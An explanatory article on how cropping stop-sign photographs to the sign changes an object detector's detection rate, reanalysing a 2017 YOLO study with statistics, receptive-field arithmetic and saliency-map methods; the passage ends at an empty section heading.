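# Cropping to the object or keeping the background: how removing context changes an object detector's detection rate

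## What a detector does with an image, and what a crop changes

An object detector is a model that takes a whole image and returns a list of boxes marking where objects of chosen kinds appear. Each box has a class label, such as "stop sign", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers use detectors in self-driving cars, traffic monitoring, factory inspection and medical imaging, mostly on images that contain many objects.

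When Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, cropped photographs of stop signs close to the edges of the sign, the detection rate fell from 30% to 11%. The most obvious possible cause is the missing context. Context means everything in the image outside the object: the surface behind it, the scene, and other objects, which Kayhan and van Gemert (2022) explicitly include in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*. But a crop changes more than the context, and seeing what else it changes requires following an image through the detector.

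### From photograph to boxes

For illustration, suppose a phone takes a 4,032 × 3,024 pixel photograph of a road, in which a stop sign is 100 pixels across. Suppose also that the detector belongs to the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, like the one in the 2017 test.

The software first shrinks the photograph, because the network works on much smaller inputs. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) reduced this to 416 for YOLOv2, and the current software from the company Ultralytics defaults to 640. The usual way to fit a 4:3 photograph into a square is letterboxing, which Ultralytics' guide *GPU-Accelerated Preprocessing with NVIDIA DALI* describes. The software divides the target width and height by the image's width and height, scales both sides by the smaller ratio, and fills the remaining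 space with grey. At 640 pixels the road photograph becomes 640 by 480, with 80 rows of grey above and 80 below, though by default the software trims that padding where it can. The RT-DETR models in the same package instead stretch each image to the full square, which would leave our sign a third taller than it is wide.

The detector then passes the image through a convolutional network, which has many layers of small filters. Some of these layers also reduce the resolution, so the output is a coarse grid of cells, each holding a long list of numbers, called features, that describe the image around that spot. YOLOv2 shrinks the image by a factor of 32, so a 416-pixel input becomes a grid of 13 by 13 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 input pixels, but its receptive field (the part of the input that can affect its values) extends well beyond that patch.

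From these features the network produces candidate boxes. In the first YOLO each cell of a 7 by 7 grid proposes two, which makes 98. In YOLOv2 each of the 169 cells proposes five, which makes 845. During training, the cell that contains the centre of an object has the job of finding it. Every candidate box comes with a position, a width, a height and a confidence, and the confidence depends on a measure of overlap, intersection over union (IoU):

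IoU = area where two boxes overlap ÷ total area that the two boxes cover together

Intersection over union (IoU) ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for boxes that coincide. Redmon and colleagues define the confidence of a box as the probability that it contains an object, multiplied by the IoU between the box and the true outline. The network then multiplies this by the probability that the object, if there is one, is a stop sign. The final score therefore depends on both recognition and fit. If both probabilities are close to 1 but the IoU is only 0.5, the score should be about 0.5.

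Two-stage detectors, the best known of which is Faster R-CNN, use one part of the network to propose regions that may contain an object and another part to label them. They too produce many scored candidate boxes.

A confidence threshold then removes most of the candidate boxes. Ultralytics sets it at 0.25 by default. A sign that scores 0.24 is left out of the output, so it cannot be told apart there from a sign that scored 0.01. This loses information that is useful for comparing scenes with crops, but users can avoid the loss by lowering the threshold so that the software also lists low-scoring boxes.

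Several of the remaining boxes often surround the same sign. The standard way to remove the duplicates is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which drops any box whose IoU with a higher-scoring box exceeds a limit, set at 0.5 by Ultralytics. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most convolutional detectors still rely on NMS, while some newer ones, including YOLO26, can learn to produce a single box per object and skip it. NMS usually doesn't affect the detection rate, because it keeps the highest-scoring box. It can affect the rate if a setting lets boxes of different classes suppress each other. Nearly all the candidate boxes in a tight crop overlap, so a higher-scoring "clock" box could then remove a correct "stop sign" box.

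### A classifier starts from the crop

A classifier returns one label for an image without locating the object. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, distinguish classifiers from detectors such as YOLO. A road-sign classifier normally receives close crops, filled mostly by a sign that a person or another program has already found and cut out. YOLO trains on whole images, so an image filled edge to edge by a sign is unusual input for it.

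Classifiers and detectors also fail differently. A classifier trained on 17 kinds of sign will assign one of those 17 labels to any image, unless it has a class for "none of these". It may well label a dark, blurred stop sign correctly simply because the other 16 labels fit worse. A detector can return nothing, so the stop sign also has to score above a fixed threshold. Training pushes detectors towards returning nothing, because most cells in most training images contain no object. Redmon and colleagues note that these empty cells drive confidence scores towards zero, so strongly that the researchers had to reduce the cells' weight in training. High accuracy from a classifier on a set of crops is therefore poor evidence that a detector will find the signs in the same crops.

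Lu and colleagues argue against treating a tight crop as a stand-in for what happens inside a detector when it labels a box it has found. Detectors do not place their boxes very accurately, so the sign inside a box is off-centre, and in YOLO, pixels outside the box may also affect its label.

### Detection rate and average precision

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with hand-drawn ones, called the ground truth. A predicted box is a true positive if it has the right label and overlaps the object's hand-drawn box enough, usually with an IoU of at least 0.5. A predicted box that matches no object is a false positive, and an object left without a matching box is a false negative, or miss.

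An IoU threshold of 0.5 is stricter than it sounds. If a square sign is 100 pixels wide and the predicted box is the right size but 20 pixels too far right and 20 too low, the overlap is 6,400 square pixels, the combined area is 13,600, and the IoU is 0.47. That is below the threshold, so the box counts as a false positive and the sign counts as missed. For a sign 10 pixels wide, an error of only 2 pixels in each direction gives the same IoU.

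The detection rate is the share of images containing the object in which the detector reports it above a set confidence threshold. If each image contains one stop sign and the predicted box has to match it, the detection rate equals recall at that threshold, which is true positives divided by the sum of true positives and misses. Some testers check only that the label "stop sign" appears somewhere in the output. In a street scene, a red awning mislabeled as a stop sign would then count as a detection of the real sign across the road. A tight crop has no room for a box away from the sign, and a box around the entire image passes even when the box has to match. The same rule can therefore be lenient in different ways for full scenes and for crops.

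Average precision (AP) covers the whole range of score thresholds instead of just one. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. As the threshold is lowered, the detector finds more of the objects but usually makes more false reports too. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) averages AP over classes, and the version used with COCO, a popular image collection, also averages over ten IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95. In *One Metric to Measure them All*, Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2020) point out that discarding low-scoring boxes can only shrink the area, so people computing AP keep nearly all of them. They also illustrate three detectors that have exactly the same AP, although one is prone to false positives, one to misses and one to badly placed boxes.

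AP and detection rate can differ widely. In an invented example, ten photographs contain one sign each, and the detector puts a correct box on every sign with a score of 0.6 and reports nothing else. At a threshold of 0.25, its detection rate is 100% and its AP is 1. If all ten scores drop to 0.2, the detection rate falls to zero, but AP stays at 1 because it depends only on the order of the boxes, which has not changed. Oksuz's group made this point in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), writing that AP "is not confidence-score sensitive". If the ten correct boxes instead stay at 0.6 and the detector adds ten false positives at 0.9, the detection rate remains 100%, while AP, with the usual smoothing of the curve, falls to 0.5.

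When Redmon and Farhadi changed how the network proposes boxes while developing YOLOv2, recall rose from 81% to 88%, but mAP fell slightly, from 69.5 to 69.2.

Cropping can affect the detection rate and AP differently. It may lower the scores of correct boxes, which hurts the detection rate, but it also removes the background in which false positives arise, which helps AP. With the same detector and the same signs, someone measuring only AP could therefore find little harm from cropping, while someone measuring only the detection rate finds a large drop. Retention, the score without context divided by the score with context, is likewise hard to interpret without knowing which score was used.

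### Five changes in one cut

A tight crop is an image cut at or near the edges of the object, so that almost no context remains. (A looser crop keeps a margin, a strip of background usually given as a percentage of the object's width and height.) Compared with the full photograph, a tight crop differs in five ways:

1. The surroundings disappear.
2. The object fills the frame, and sits at its centre.
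3. Resizing enlarges the object's pixels without adding detail.
4. The object's proportions may change, if the software stretches images to a square.
5. The object's edges meet the border of the image.

Only the first is a loss of context in the plain sense. The change in size is easy to underestimate, so here is the arithmetic for the 100-pixel sign, with a square crop:

| | Full photograph | Tight crop |
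|---|---|---|
| Image width before resizing | 4,032 pixels | 100 pixels |
| Scaling to a 416-pixel input | × 0.103 | × 4.16 |
| Width of the sign at the input | about 10 pixels | 416 pixels |
| Width of the sign in YOLOv2 grid cells | about a third of one cell | 13 cells |
| Width of the sign at a 640-pixel input | about 16 pixels | 640 pixels |

The sign is forty times as wide in the crop as in the full image, and covers some 1,600 times the area. A sign ten pixels wide has very little detail to recognise it by, and Lu and colleagues note that YOLO is weak on small objects. According to Jocher and colleagues, one cause in recent versions is that a common training rule finds no candidate box for an object smaller than the finest grid spacing, so the network learns nothing from that object. At 416 pixels, the problem would be that few road photographs used for training show a sign that fills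 the whole picture. It is therefore hard to predict from size alone whether the crop should help or hurt.

When the full photograph is shrunk for the network, the sign goes from 100 pixels to 10 in each direction. A crop keeps all 100 and stretches them over 416, so the sign is blurry but carries more information than the 10-pixel version. Lu and colleagues observe that cropping and rescaling add no features to a poor image of a sign. That is true relative to the photograph stored on the phone, but the crop does add detail relative to the shrunken copy the network would otherwise receive. If a detector finds the small sign in the scene and misses the large one in the crop, a lack of detail on the sign is therefore an unlikely reason.

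An object's proportions in the detector's input depend on the resizing method. A stop sign seen at an angle might measure 70 pixels by 100. Letterboxing enlarges that crop to 291 by 416 pixels and can add about 62 pixels of grey on either side, giving the sign a background not found on any street. Stretching makes the crop 416 by 416, which removes the narrowing caused by the angle. If a detector stretches every image, the full photograph may distort the sign while a square crop preserves its proportions. Redmon and colleagues report that the first YOLO handled unusual proportions badly, so a tester should at least know which resizing method the software uses.

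In the street, a strip of sky or foliage sets off the sign's outline on every side. In a tight crop, the octagon's top, bottom, left and right edges coincide with the edges of the image, so the filters there process the sign's edge against whatever filler the network adds. Background still fills the corners, which make up 17% of even a perfect crop because a regular octagon covers 83% of the square around it.

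### Perturbations and patches

Cropped and full images can also be compared when someone has altered the image on purpose. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image or object computed to make a model give a wrong output. It can make a classifier or detector assign the wrong label, and it can also make a detector miss an object or draw a box where there is none. The change can be a faint pattern spread over every pixel, too weak for a person to notice. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one visible region, such as a sticker, which may be on the object or away from it. A tight crop removes a patch that is away from the object, but keeps one that is on the object and enlarges both together.

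## The 2017 stop-sign test: the same signs in the scene and cropped

The fall from 30% to 11% comes from a July 2017 study in which Lu and colleagues tested whether a stop sign with an adversarial perturbation would still fool a detector as a car drove towards it. They found that it mostly did not, though five months later *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented stop signs that did. In the July study, the detection rate for unaltered signs, both in the street scene and cropped from it, served only as a baseline for judging the altered ones, and the published analysis of the unaltered images is short.

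### Photographs, crops and prints

The researchers took 180 photographs of stop signs with an iPhone 7 from the passenger window of a car, at various distances and angles and in varying light. They describe the photographs as a random sample of normal driving, without extreme weather. For the detector, they used Darkflow, an open-source version of YOLO pretrained on COCO, which includes "stop sign" as a class.

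The main comparison uses the first 100 photographs. The researchers ran the detector on each full photograph, cropped it by hand close to the sign's edges, and ran the detector again on the crop.

The researchers did the same with the last 30 photographs because they also wanted to attack a traffic-sign classifier. It had been trained on German signs and did not recognise American stop signs, so they taught it using crops from the first 150 photographs, which left 30 it had never seen. The detection rates for those 30 still come from YOLO, so they are a small repeat of the main test.

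Finally, the researchers printed the crops on A4 paper and photographed the prints with a webcam from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. These are the detection rates for the clean images:

| | Full photograph | Tight crop | Print at 0.5 m | Print at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 photographs | 30% | 11% | 65% | 28% |
| Last 30 photographs | 37% | 14% | 67% | 30% |

In the smaller set of 30 signs, 37% is 11 signs and 14% is presumably 4, although 4 out of 30 is closer to 13%. The results from the two sets agree well.

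Lu and colleagues do not report the confidence threshold, the detector's input size, or whether a box had to match the sign to count as a detection. They also give only totals, so readers can't tell which signs the detector found in the street but not in the crop.

### Why the detector missed most signs in the street

YOLO found only 30% of the stop signs. Lu and colleagues attributed the low rate to distance, since YOLO is weak on small objects and many of the signs were too far from the car for it to find easily. In their October paper, they saw the same weakness in video. As a sign shrank in the image, YOLO lost it well before Faster R-CNN did, and YOLO worked better on higher-resolution footage.

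Measurements by another group make this explanation believable. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) used a phone to film an unaltered, full-size stop sign at the roadside, starting 45 metres away. They calculated each detection rate from at least 400 video frames. YOLOv2 detected the sign in every frame up to 10 metres, in 71.3% of frames between 10 and 15 metres, in 31.3% between 15 and 20 metres, and in none beyond that. The later YOLOv3 detected it in every frame up to 20 metres and in 80.1% between 20 and 25 metres. A 30% detection rate is therefore roughly typical of an early YOLO at 15 to 20 metres, and a mixture of nearer and farther signs could easily average the same.

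However, the low starting rate limits the test. The detector found only 30 of the 100 signs before cropping, and those were probably the nearer and better-lit ones. Cropping could not reduce detection of the other 70 because the detector had already missed them, though it could have helped the detector find some.

Lu and colleagues think the signs that the detector missed in the street were probably distant or badly lit, problems that cropping does not fix, though they acknowledge that one might expect many of these signs to improve because a crop makes a small sign larger. The detector also missed some cropped signs that it had found in the street. These signs had lost their background, which suggests to the researchers that the background "provides some feature information to the detector".

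By October Lu and colleagues were more cautious, and wrote that the value of context information to a detector "remains moot". The general idea that background affects detection has since gained support. In *ContextShift* (2026), five current detectors missed between 90% and 227% more objects per image when the researchers substituted other natural backgrounds. That makes it more plausible that background also mattered in the 2017 test, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in detection came from the background.

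### How far to trust the two percentages

Retention is 11/30, or 37%, and in the smaller set it is 4/11, or 36%. Retention compares two detection rates, so it does not measure the share of signs found in the street that were still found after cropping. The 11 signs found as crops might all be among the 30 found in the street, or none of them might be.

Both rates also come from only 100 photographs, so another drive would have produced somewhat different figures. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. The usual textbook formula, the Wald interval, does this badly for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. Kahouadji (2025), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals*, simulated samples of 1 to 100 observations with true rates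 from 1% to 99%. The 95% Wald interval reached 95% coverage in only 14% of the combinations, compared with 61% for the Wilson interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends against Wald-type intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

With *h* signs found, *m* missed and *n* in total, the Wilson interval is:

(h + z²/2 ± z × √(hm/n + z²/4)) ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96 for 95%

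For the crops, *h* is 11, *m* is 89 and *n* is 100. The formula becomes (12.92 ± 6.43) ÷ 103.84, which gives an interval of about 6% to 19%. For the full photographs it gives about 22% to 40%. (A shortcut is to add two hits and two misses to the counts and then use the textbook formula, which here gives almost the same answer.)

These intervals do not overlap, which is decent evidence of a real difference. In the smaller set they overlap, at about 22% to 54% for the full photographs and 5% to 30% for the crops. Comparing separate intervals ignores that the same signs appear in both conditions, so it is not the best way to analyse this test.

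In a paired test, the informative signs are those detected in only one of the two conditions, either in the scene or cropped. If cropping made no difference, each of these signs would be equally likely to be detected in either condition. The p-value of the sign test (named after plus and minus signs, not road signs) is the probability that tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

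Doing this properly requires the result for each photograph. Without those results we can still work out the two extremes:

| | Lost by cropping | Gained by cropping | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100, every sign found in a crop also found in the scene | 19 | 0 | 0.000004 |
| First 100, no sign found in both | 30 | 11 | 0.004 |
| Last 30, every sign found in a crop also found in the scene | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
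| Last 30, no sign found in both | 11 | 4 | 0.12 |

The correct figure for the first 100 photographs is between those in the top two rows. It is probably nearer the first, because Lu and colleagues write as though the signs missed in the street were also missed after cropping. Even the least favourable case gives a p-value of about 0.004, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The last 30 photographs also show a fall, but they could not have established it reliably on their own.

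The sign test treats the photographs as independent, but Lu and colleagues do not say that they photographed 180 different signs. If they took several pictures of each sign while driving up to it, the 100 photographs contain less information than photographs of 100 separate signs would, and the p-values are too small.

A small p-value shows only that cropping made a difference. Cropping changes more than the background, and testing more photographs would not identify which change was responsible.

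### The same crops on paper

The photographs of the printed crops are a better clue to the cause. At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the printed signs, compared with 11% when it received the same crops as image files. Lu and colleagues call this difference surprising, and it is also hard to reconcile with part of their explanation.

The detector found 65 signs on paper, and it had found at most 11 of those as digital crops. It therefore found on paper at least 54 of the 89 signs that it had missed as crops. Printing a crop and photographing the print cannot add real detail to the sign, so most of the missed crops already contained enough detail for this detector to recognise the sign. Poor image quality may explain some of the misses, but the way the crop presented the sign to the detector must explain many of the others.

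By the same arithmetic, the detector missed at least 35 signs in the original street photographs but found them in paper copies without the surroundings.

Evidence from a similar procedure suggests that printing and photographing an image does not make it easier to recognise. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed ordinary images, photographed the prints with a phone, and cropped each photograph back to the edges of the original image. A classifier's accuracy on the clean images fell in all twelve of their randomly chosen sets, by between 1 and 11 percentage points. They tested a classifier rather than a detector, so the comparison is loose, but Lu and colleagues also saw printing do some harm with their own detector. When they fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it, the detector picked up the prints later than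 it picked up an actual sign. They attribute this to the prints being smaller, blurrier and less reflective.

Kurakin and colleagues cropped the surroundings away again, but Lu and colleagues kept them because they wanted the prints to stand in for real signs seen by a camera. The street from the original photograph was gone, apart from any scraps left in the corners of the crop. The prints were instead surrounded by whatever lay behind the sheet and, unless someone trimmed the paper, probably some white margin. Lu and colleagues describe the prints as simulating real signs "with natural background", but give no further details of the setting.

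The print also filled much less of the frame than the sign in a tight crop. Logitech's *C922 PRO HD STREAM WEBCAM* page lists a diagonal field of view of 78 degrees. If the researchers used the full widescreen frame, it covered a width of about 71 centimetres from half a metre away and 2.1 metres from one and a half metres away. A sign as wide as an A4 sheet, 21 centimetres, would then fill about 30% of the frame's width at the shorter distance and 10% at the longer one.

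The detection rate was 11% when the sign filled the frame, 65% when it took up perhaps a third of the width, and 28% when it took up perhaps a tenth. This pattern would fit a detector that worked best on medium-sized signs, or one that needed a contrasting background to pick out the octagon, as long as the sign was not too small. Lu and colleagues mention both possibilities when they suggest that the detector does better with a "high contrast background" than when the object dominates the frame.

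The photographs of the prints at two distances come closest in the study to testing size alone, because the sheets, printer and camera were the same. Moving the camera back added background, but the detection rate fell by 37 percentage points, almost twice the drop from cropping the street photographs. The extra background evidently didn't make up for the smaller sign. If a change in size can change this detector's rate that much, the enlargement in a tight crop could plausibly account for much of the original drop from 30% to 11%.

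However, going from digital crops to prints changed more than size and surround. The researchers used a webcam instead of a phone, and the light fell on a sheet of paper instead of a sign in the street. Logitech says the webcam also corrects for poor light automatically, which may have helped the detector find some of the darker signs. Photographing a print can also smooth the blocky pixels of an enlarged crop. The prints still make it much less likely that the detector can find a stop sign only when there is a junction, a pole or a road around it. They don't show whether the tight crops failed because they had no surround at all or because the sign was too large. Deciding that would take a test that changes the background while keeping the sign the same size.

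## How pixels outside the object reach the decision

The background can affect whether a detector finds a stop sign only if information from it reaches the features that determine the score of the sign's box. In a convolutional network, that information spreads layer by layer, because each layer combines neighbouring values from the previous one.

### How a receptive field grows

A 3 by 3 filter in the first layer computes each of its values from nine pixels. A second 3 by 3 filter uses nine of those values, which together cover 5 by 5 pixels, and a third extends this to 7 by 7. Pooling layers make the covered area grow faster. A typical pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block, which halves the resolution, so every later filter spans twice as many input pixels.

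Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for networks with a single path from input to output:

receptive field = 1 + the sum, over all layers, of (filter width − 1) × step

The step is the distance, in input pixels, between neighbouring values entering the layer. It starts at 1 and doubles with each 2 by 2 pooling layer. Here is the calculation for an invented network with five pairs of 3 by 3 convolution and 2 by 2 pooling, followed by one more convolution:

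| Layers | Step | Added by convolution | Added by pooling | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 pixels |
| Second pair | 2 | 4 | 2 | 10 pixels |
| Third pair | 4 | 8 | 4 | 22 pixels |
| Fourth pair | 8 | 16 | 8 | 46 pixels |
| Fifth pair | 16 | 32 | 16 | 94 pixels |
| Last convolution | 32 | 64 | – | 158 pixels |

Even this small network computes each output value from a square of 158 by 158 pixels. The stop sign in the road photograph is 10 pixels wide at a 416-pixel input, so it covers less than half a percent of that square.

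In real networks, each output value can depend on a wider area of the image. Araujo and colleagues calculate a width of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101, three image classifiers whose layers also form the first part of many detectors. With ResNet-101 and a 416-pixel input, every output value can depend on every pixel in the image.

### Theoretical reach and actual influence

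The formula gives the theoretical receptive field, which includes every pixel that can affect a value, however slightly. Pixels near its edge usually have little effect because few routes through the network connect them to the output. In a stack of three 3 by 3 filters, a corner pixel of the 7 by 7 field has one route to the output, while the central pixel has 49. The middle nine pixels have about half of all the routes.

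Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They proved for simplified networks that influence falls off from the centre, roughly following a bell curve. The area with non-negligible influence, called the effective receptive field, widens only with the square root of the number of layers, so a network needs four times as many layers to double its width. Shrinking the image inside the network widens this area faster.

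A network trained to label every pixel in street scenes had a theoretical receptive field 505 pixels wide, but its effective receptive field was only about 100 pixels wide before training and almost 150 after it.

That network was not a detector, but its numbers show the rough scale. With an effective field of 150 pixels, a value centred on a 10-pixel sign would draw on about 70 pixels of surroundings in each direction, or seven times the sign's width. A value at the centre of a 150-pixel sign would depend almost entirely on the sign. The same detector can therefore use a lot of context for a distant object and very little for a near one. Background close to the object will usually affect the result more than background farther from it.

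### Where each design crops

Kayhan and van Gemert sort detectors by whether they crop the input image, crop the feature map, or do not crop at all.

*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, which crops its input. It selects about 2,000 regions of an image, stretches each to 227 by 227 pixels, and passes each one separately through a convolutional network. Nothing outside a crop can affect its features. The original R-CNN keeps 16 pixels of surroundings on every side of the stretched region, so Kayhan and van Gemert's description of the design as having no context is not quite accurate. Each margin is about 8% of the region's width, and together the margins make up 26% of the area that the network receives. R-CNN also trains on such crops, so a close crop is ordinary input for the part that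 assigns labels.

Faster R-CNN passes the whole image through the convolutional layers once, then cuts regions out of the feature map. By then, each value in the map mixes information from its entire receptive field. *Faster R-CNN* (2015) gives the width of that field as 171 or 228 pixels at the stage that proposes regions, depending on the network. The paper calls these fields "effective", but 228 is the theoretical width given by the receptive-field formula. Cropping the feature map therefore leaves information about the surroundings in the values that remain.

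YOLO processes the whole image without cropping. In the first version, each box depends on the entire image because the network ends in two fully connected layers, where every output depends on every value in the feature map. This version misclassified background as an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, and Redmon and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger context.

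It is hard to remove a detector's access to pixels outside the object. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) tried to narrow YOLOv2's receptive field by replacing its later filters with 1 by 1 filters, but accuracy on ordinary images was poor. Smaller filters also reduce the network's capacity, so the lost context may not be the only reason.

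Transformer detectors give every position in the image direct access to every other. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, in which a convolutional network first shrinks the image by a factor of 32. An encoder then applies self-attention, which updates the features at each position using a weighted combination of features from all positions. The network computes the weights from the features, so a distant position can count for as much as a neighbouring one.

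When Carion and colleagues removed DETR's encoder, AP on COCO fell from 40.6 to 36.7, and on large objects from 60.2 to 54.2. The drop only roughly indicates how much context contributes, because the change also removed about a fifth of the model's parameters, and the rest of the model could still use the whole image. On a large object, self-attention may help mainly by connecting distant parts of the object itself. DETR's later layers concentrated mostly on extremities such as heads and legs, so a model that can use the whole image does not necessarily use it evenly.

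Jocher and colleagues report that YOLO is still the most widely deployed family of real-time detectors, and that transformer detectors have narrowed the gap in accuracy. Some transformer detectors use sparse attention, in which each position draws on a few sampled points instead of all of them. Anyone testing a current detector should assume it has access to much or all of the scene.

### Why training favours context

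A detector with access to background pixels learns to use them only through training, which adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the correct answers. The loss of the first YOLO adds up squared errors in each box's position, size and confidence, and in the class probabilities. These errors compare the network's output with the hand-drawn boxes and labels, regardless of which pixels produced the output.

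If most stop signs in the training images stand beside a road, a feature that responds to roads helps predict the label "stop sign". Training then strengthens the link between that feature and the label, just as for a feature that responds to red octagons. To discourage this, researchers have to change the loss or the training images, as Saha and colleagues did in other experiments.

Kayhan and van Gemert tested how far this can go, using images in which they controlled the surroundings completely. Each image was a two-by-two grid of small clothing pictures. The top-left quadrant held either a pullover or a shirt, and the network had to tell which. The other three quadrants served as context. In the fully correlated version, a dress, a coat and a bag always accompanied the pullover, while trousers, a sandal and an ankle boot always accompanied the shirt. The researchers built a small network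 for each way of cropping and trained it five times, with these average accuracies:

| Other three quadrants | Input cropped | Feature map cropped | No crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 87.9% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Random clothing | 87.9% | 86.7% | 83.7% |
| Clothing that matches the label with 75% probability | 87.9% | 89.3% | 90.4% |
| Clothing that always matches the label | 87.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
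| Always matches in training, swapped in the test | 87.9% | 1.8% | 0% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so 0% means that the uncropped network relied on the surroundings every time, even with the shirt or pullover in full view. This is likely because the surroundings alone brought the training error close to zero, so learning the difference between the two garments could reduce it little further. Random clothing in the surroundings could not mislead the uncropped network systematically, but it still lowered its accuracy by about three percentage points compared with a black background.

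The network that cropped its feature map did almost as badly when the context was swapped. It had two convolution and two pooling layers, and if the pooling was the usual 2 by 2, its receptive field was only 10 pixels wide, as in the second row of the earlier calculation. At the edge of the crop, the receptive field then extended only a few pixels into the neighbouring pictures, which are 28 pixels wide, so a thin strip of surroundings was apparently enough to decide the label.

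The experiment exaggerates what happens in practice. The networks were tiny, the one that cropped its input received the garment's true location, and the task was to choose between two labels, not to find an object. Real backgrounds also rarely predict a label perfectly. The researchers' other test, in which they hid the backgrounds of COCO photographs, is closer to normal use.

An experiment with a full-size detector found a weaker dependence, even on a cue that was always present in training. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, placed a coloured dot at a top corner of the box around every stop sign and fire hydrant in COCO, and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. On images without dots, the detector's AP was lower by a relative 12.7% for stop signs and 11.0% for hydrants, but was no lower for other classes. The detector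 had learned to use the dot, but it could still find most of these objects without it. Much of the difference between the two experiments may arise because stop signs are easy to recognise, while shirts are easily confused with pullovers.

### When the background tips the decision

A simple calculation illustrates why it matters how visible the object is. A score *p* can be written as log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. The usual confidence threshold of 0.25 is −1.1 in log-odds.

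Suppose that every candidate box starts at −3, because most boxes contain no object. A small, blurred sign adds 1.5, a clear sign adds 5, and a road scene adds 1:

| What the image contains | Log-odds | Score | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sign in a road scene | −0.5 | 0.38 | Yes |
| Weak sign without the scene | −1.5 | 0.18 | No |
| Clear sign in a road scene | 3 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Clear sign without the scene | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
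| Road scene without a sign | −2 | 0.12 | No |

The road adds the same amount of evidence for both signs, but only the weak sign needs it to pass the threshold. With these numbers, removing the scene turns a detection into a miss for exactly those signs whose own evidence is between 0.9 and 1.9. The detector misses weaker signs even with the scene and finds stronger ones without it.

How far the detection rate falls therefore depends on how many of the tested signs lie in that range and how much the detector relies on context. A test on signs photographed from nearby could show almost no loss, even if the same detector shows a large loss on more distant signs.

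This example shows why weakly visible objects depend most on context, but it simplifies how the network works. A real detector's layers mix information from the sign and the scene instead of keeping a separate total for each, so a road may help one sign more than another, and an unlikely setting such as a kitchen may lower the score. The example also leaves the sign unchanged, whereas a tight crop enlarges it, which changes the sign's own contribution to the score.

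### Maps of influence

For a single detection, researchers can estimate which parts of the image mattered and draw the result as a heat map, usually called a saliency map. D-RISE, the method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced, needs only the detector's inputs and outputs:

1. Generate several thousand random masks (usually 5,000), each of which hides about half of the image in soft-edged patches.
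2. Run the detector on every masked image.
3. Find the candidate box that best matches the original detection. The measure of the match multiplies the IoU by the similarity of the class probabilities and, if the detector provides one, by the probability that the box contains an object.
4. Add up the masks, giving more weight to those with a better match.

The map is brightest where leaving the image visible helped the detector most. Step 3 can use any box, so testers can also make a map for a sign the detector missed.

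The maps show that detectors use pixels outside the object's box. For sinks, the maps were often bright above the box, where the tap is, and for skis, the poles mattered. The object still usually has the strongest influence. For 97% of YOLOv3's detections on COCO, the brightest point was inside the box.

Petsiuk and colleagues also used the planted dots to check their method, since they knew what the detector had learned. When they moved a dot into the background, the detector sometimes reported a fire hydrant there, and the map correctly highlighted the dot. They also replaced the detector's trained weights with random ones, and the maps became unintelligible. This is reassuring because some methods for classifiers produce nearly the same map with random weights, so their maps reveal little about what the model has learned.

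Gradient maps are faster but require access to the inside of the network. They show how much a score would change if each pixel, or each value in an intermediate layer, changed very slightly. Grad-CAM, a well-known gradient method, was designed for classifiers. On YOLOv3 it highlighted all objects of similar classes instead of the one being explained, so Saha and colleagues had to modify it to explain individual detections. Even a correct gradient only describes the effect of a small change, and may poorly predict what happens when the whole background is removed.

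D-RISE also has limits, especially for small objects. Its masks usually use a 16-by-16 grid, so each cell is 26 pixels wide for a 416-pixel input. The 10-pixel sign fits inside one cell, so the map cannot separate it from the pole or the sky next to it. Finer masks help, but they require more runs. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) also points out that the reasoning behind random masking holds strictly only for infinitely many varied masks, so faint patches on a map may be noise.

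A bright patch in the map's background is good evidence that hiding that area affected this particular detection, but not of whether the road helped the detector identify the sign or only provided contrast around the octagon. The detector can also depend on background areas that appear dark. If a pole and a road marking each provide the same clue, hiding one may change little while the other remains visible. The map also can't predict how many signs a detector would miss without their surroundings, so testers have to remove the background from many images and count the detections.

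## Removing the background while the object stays in place

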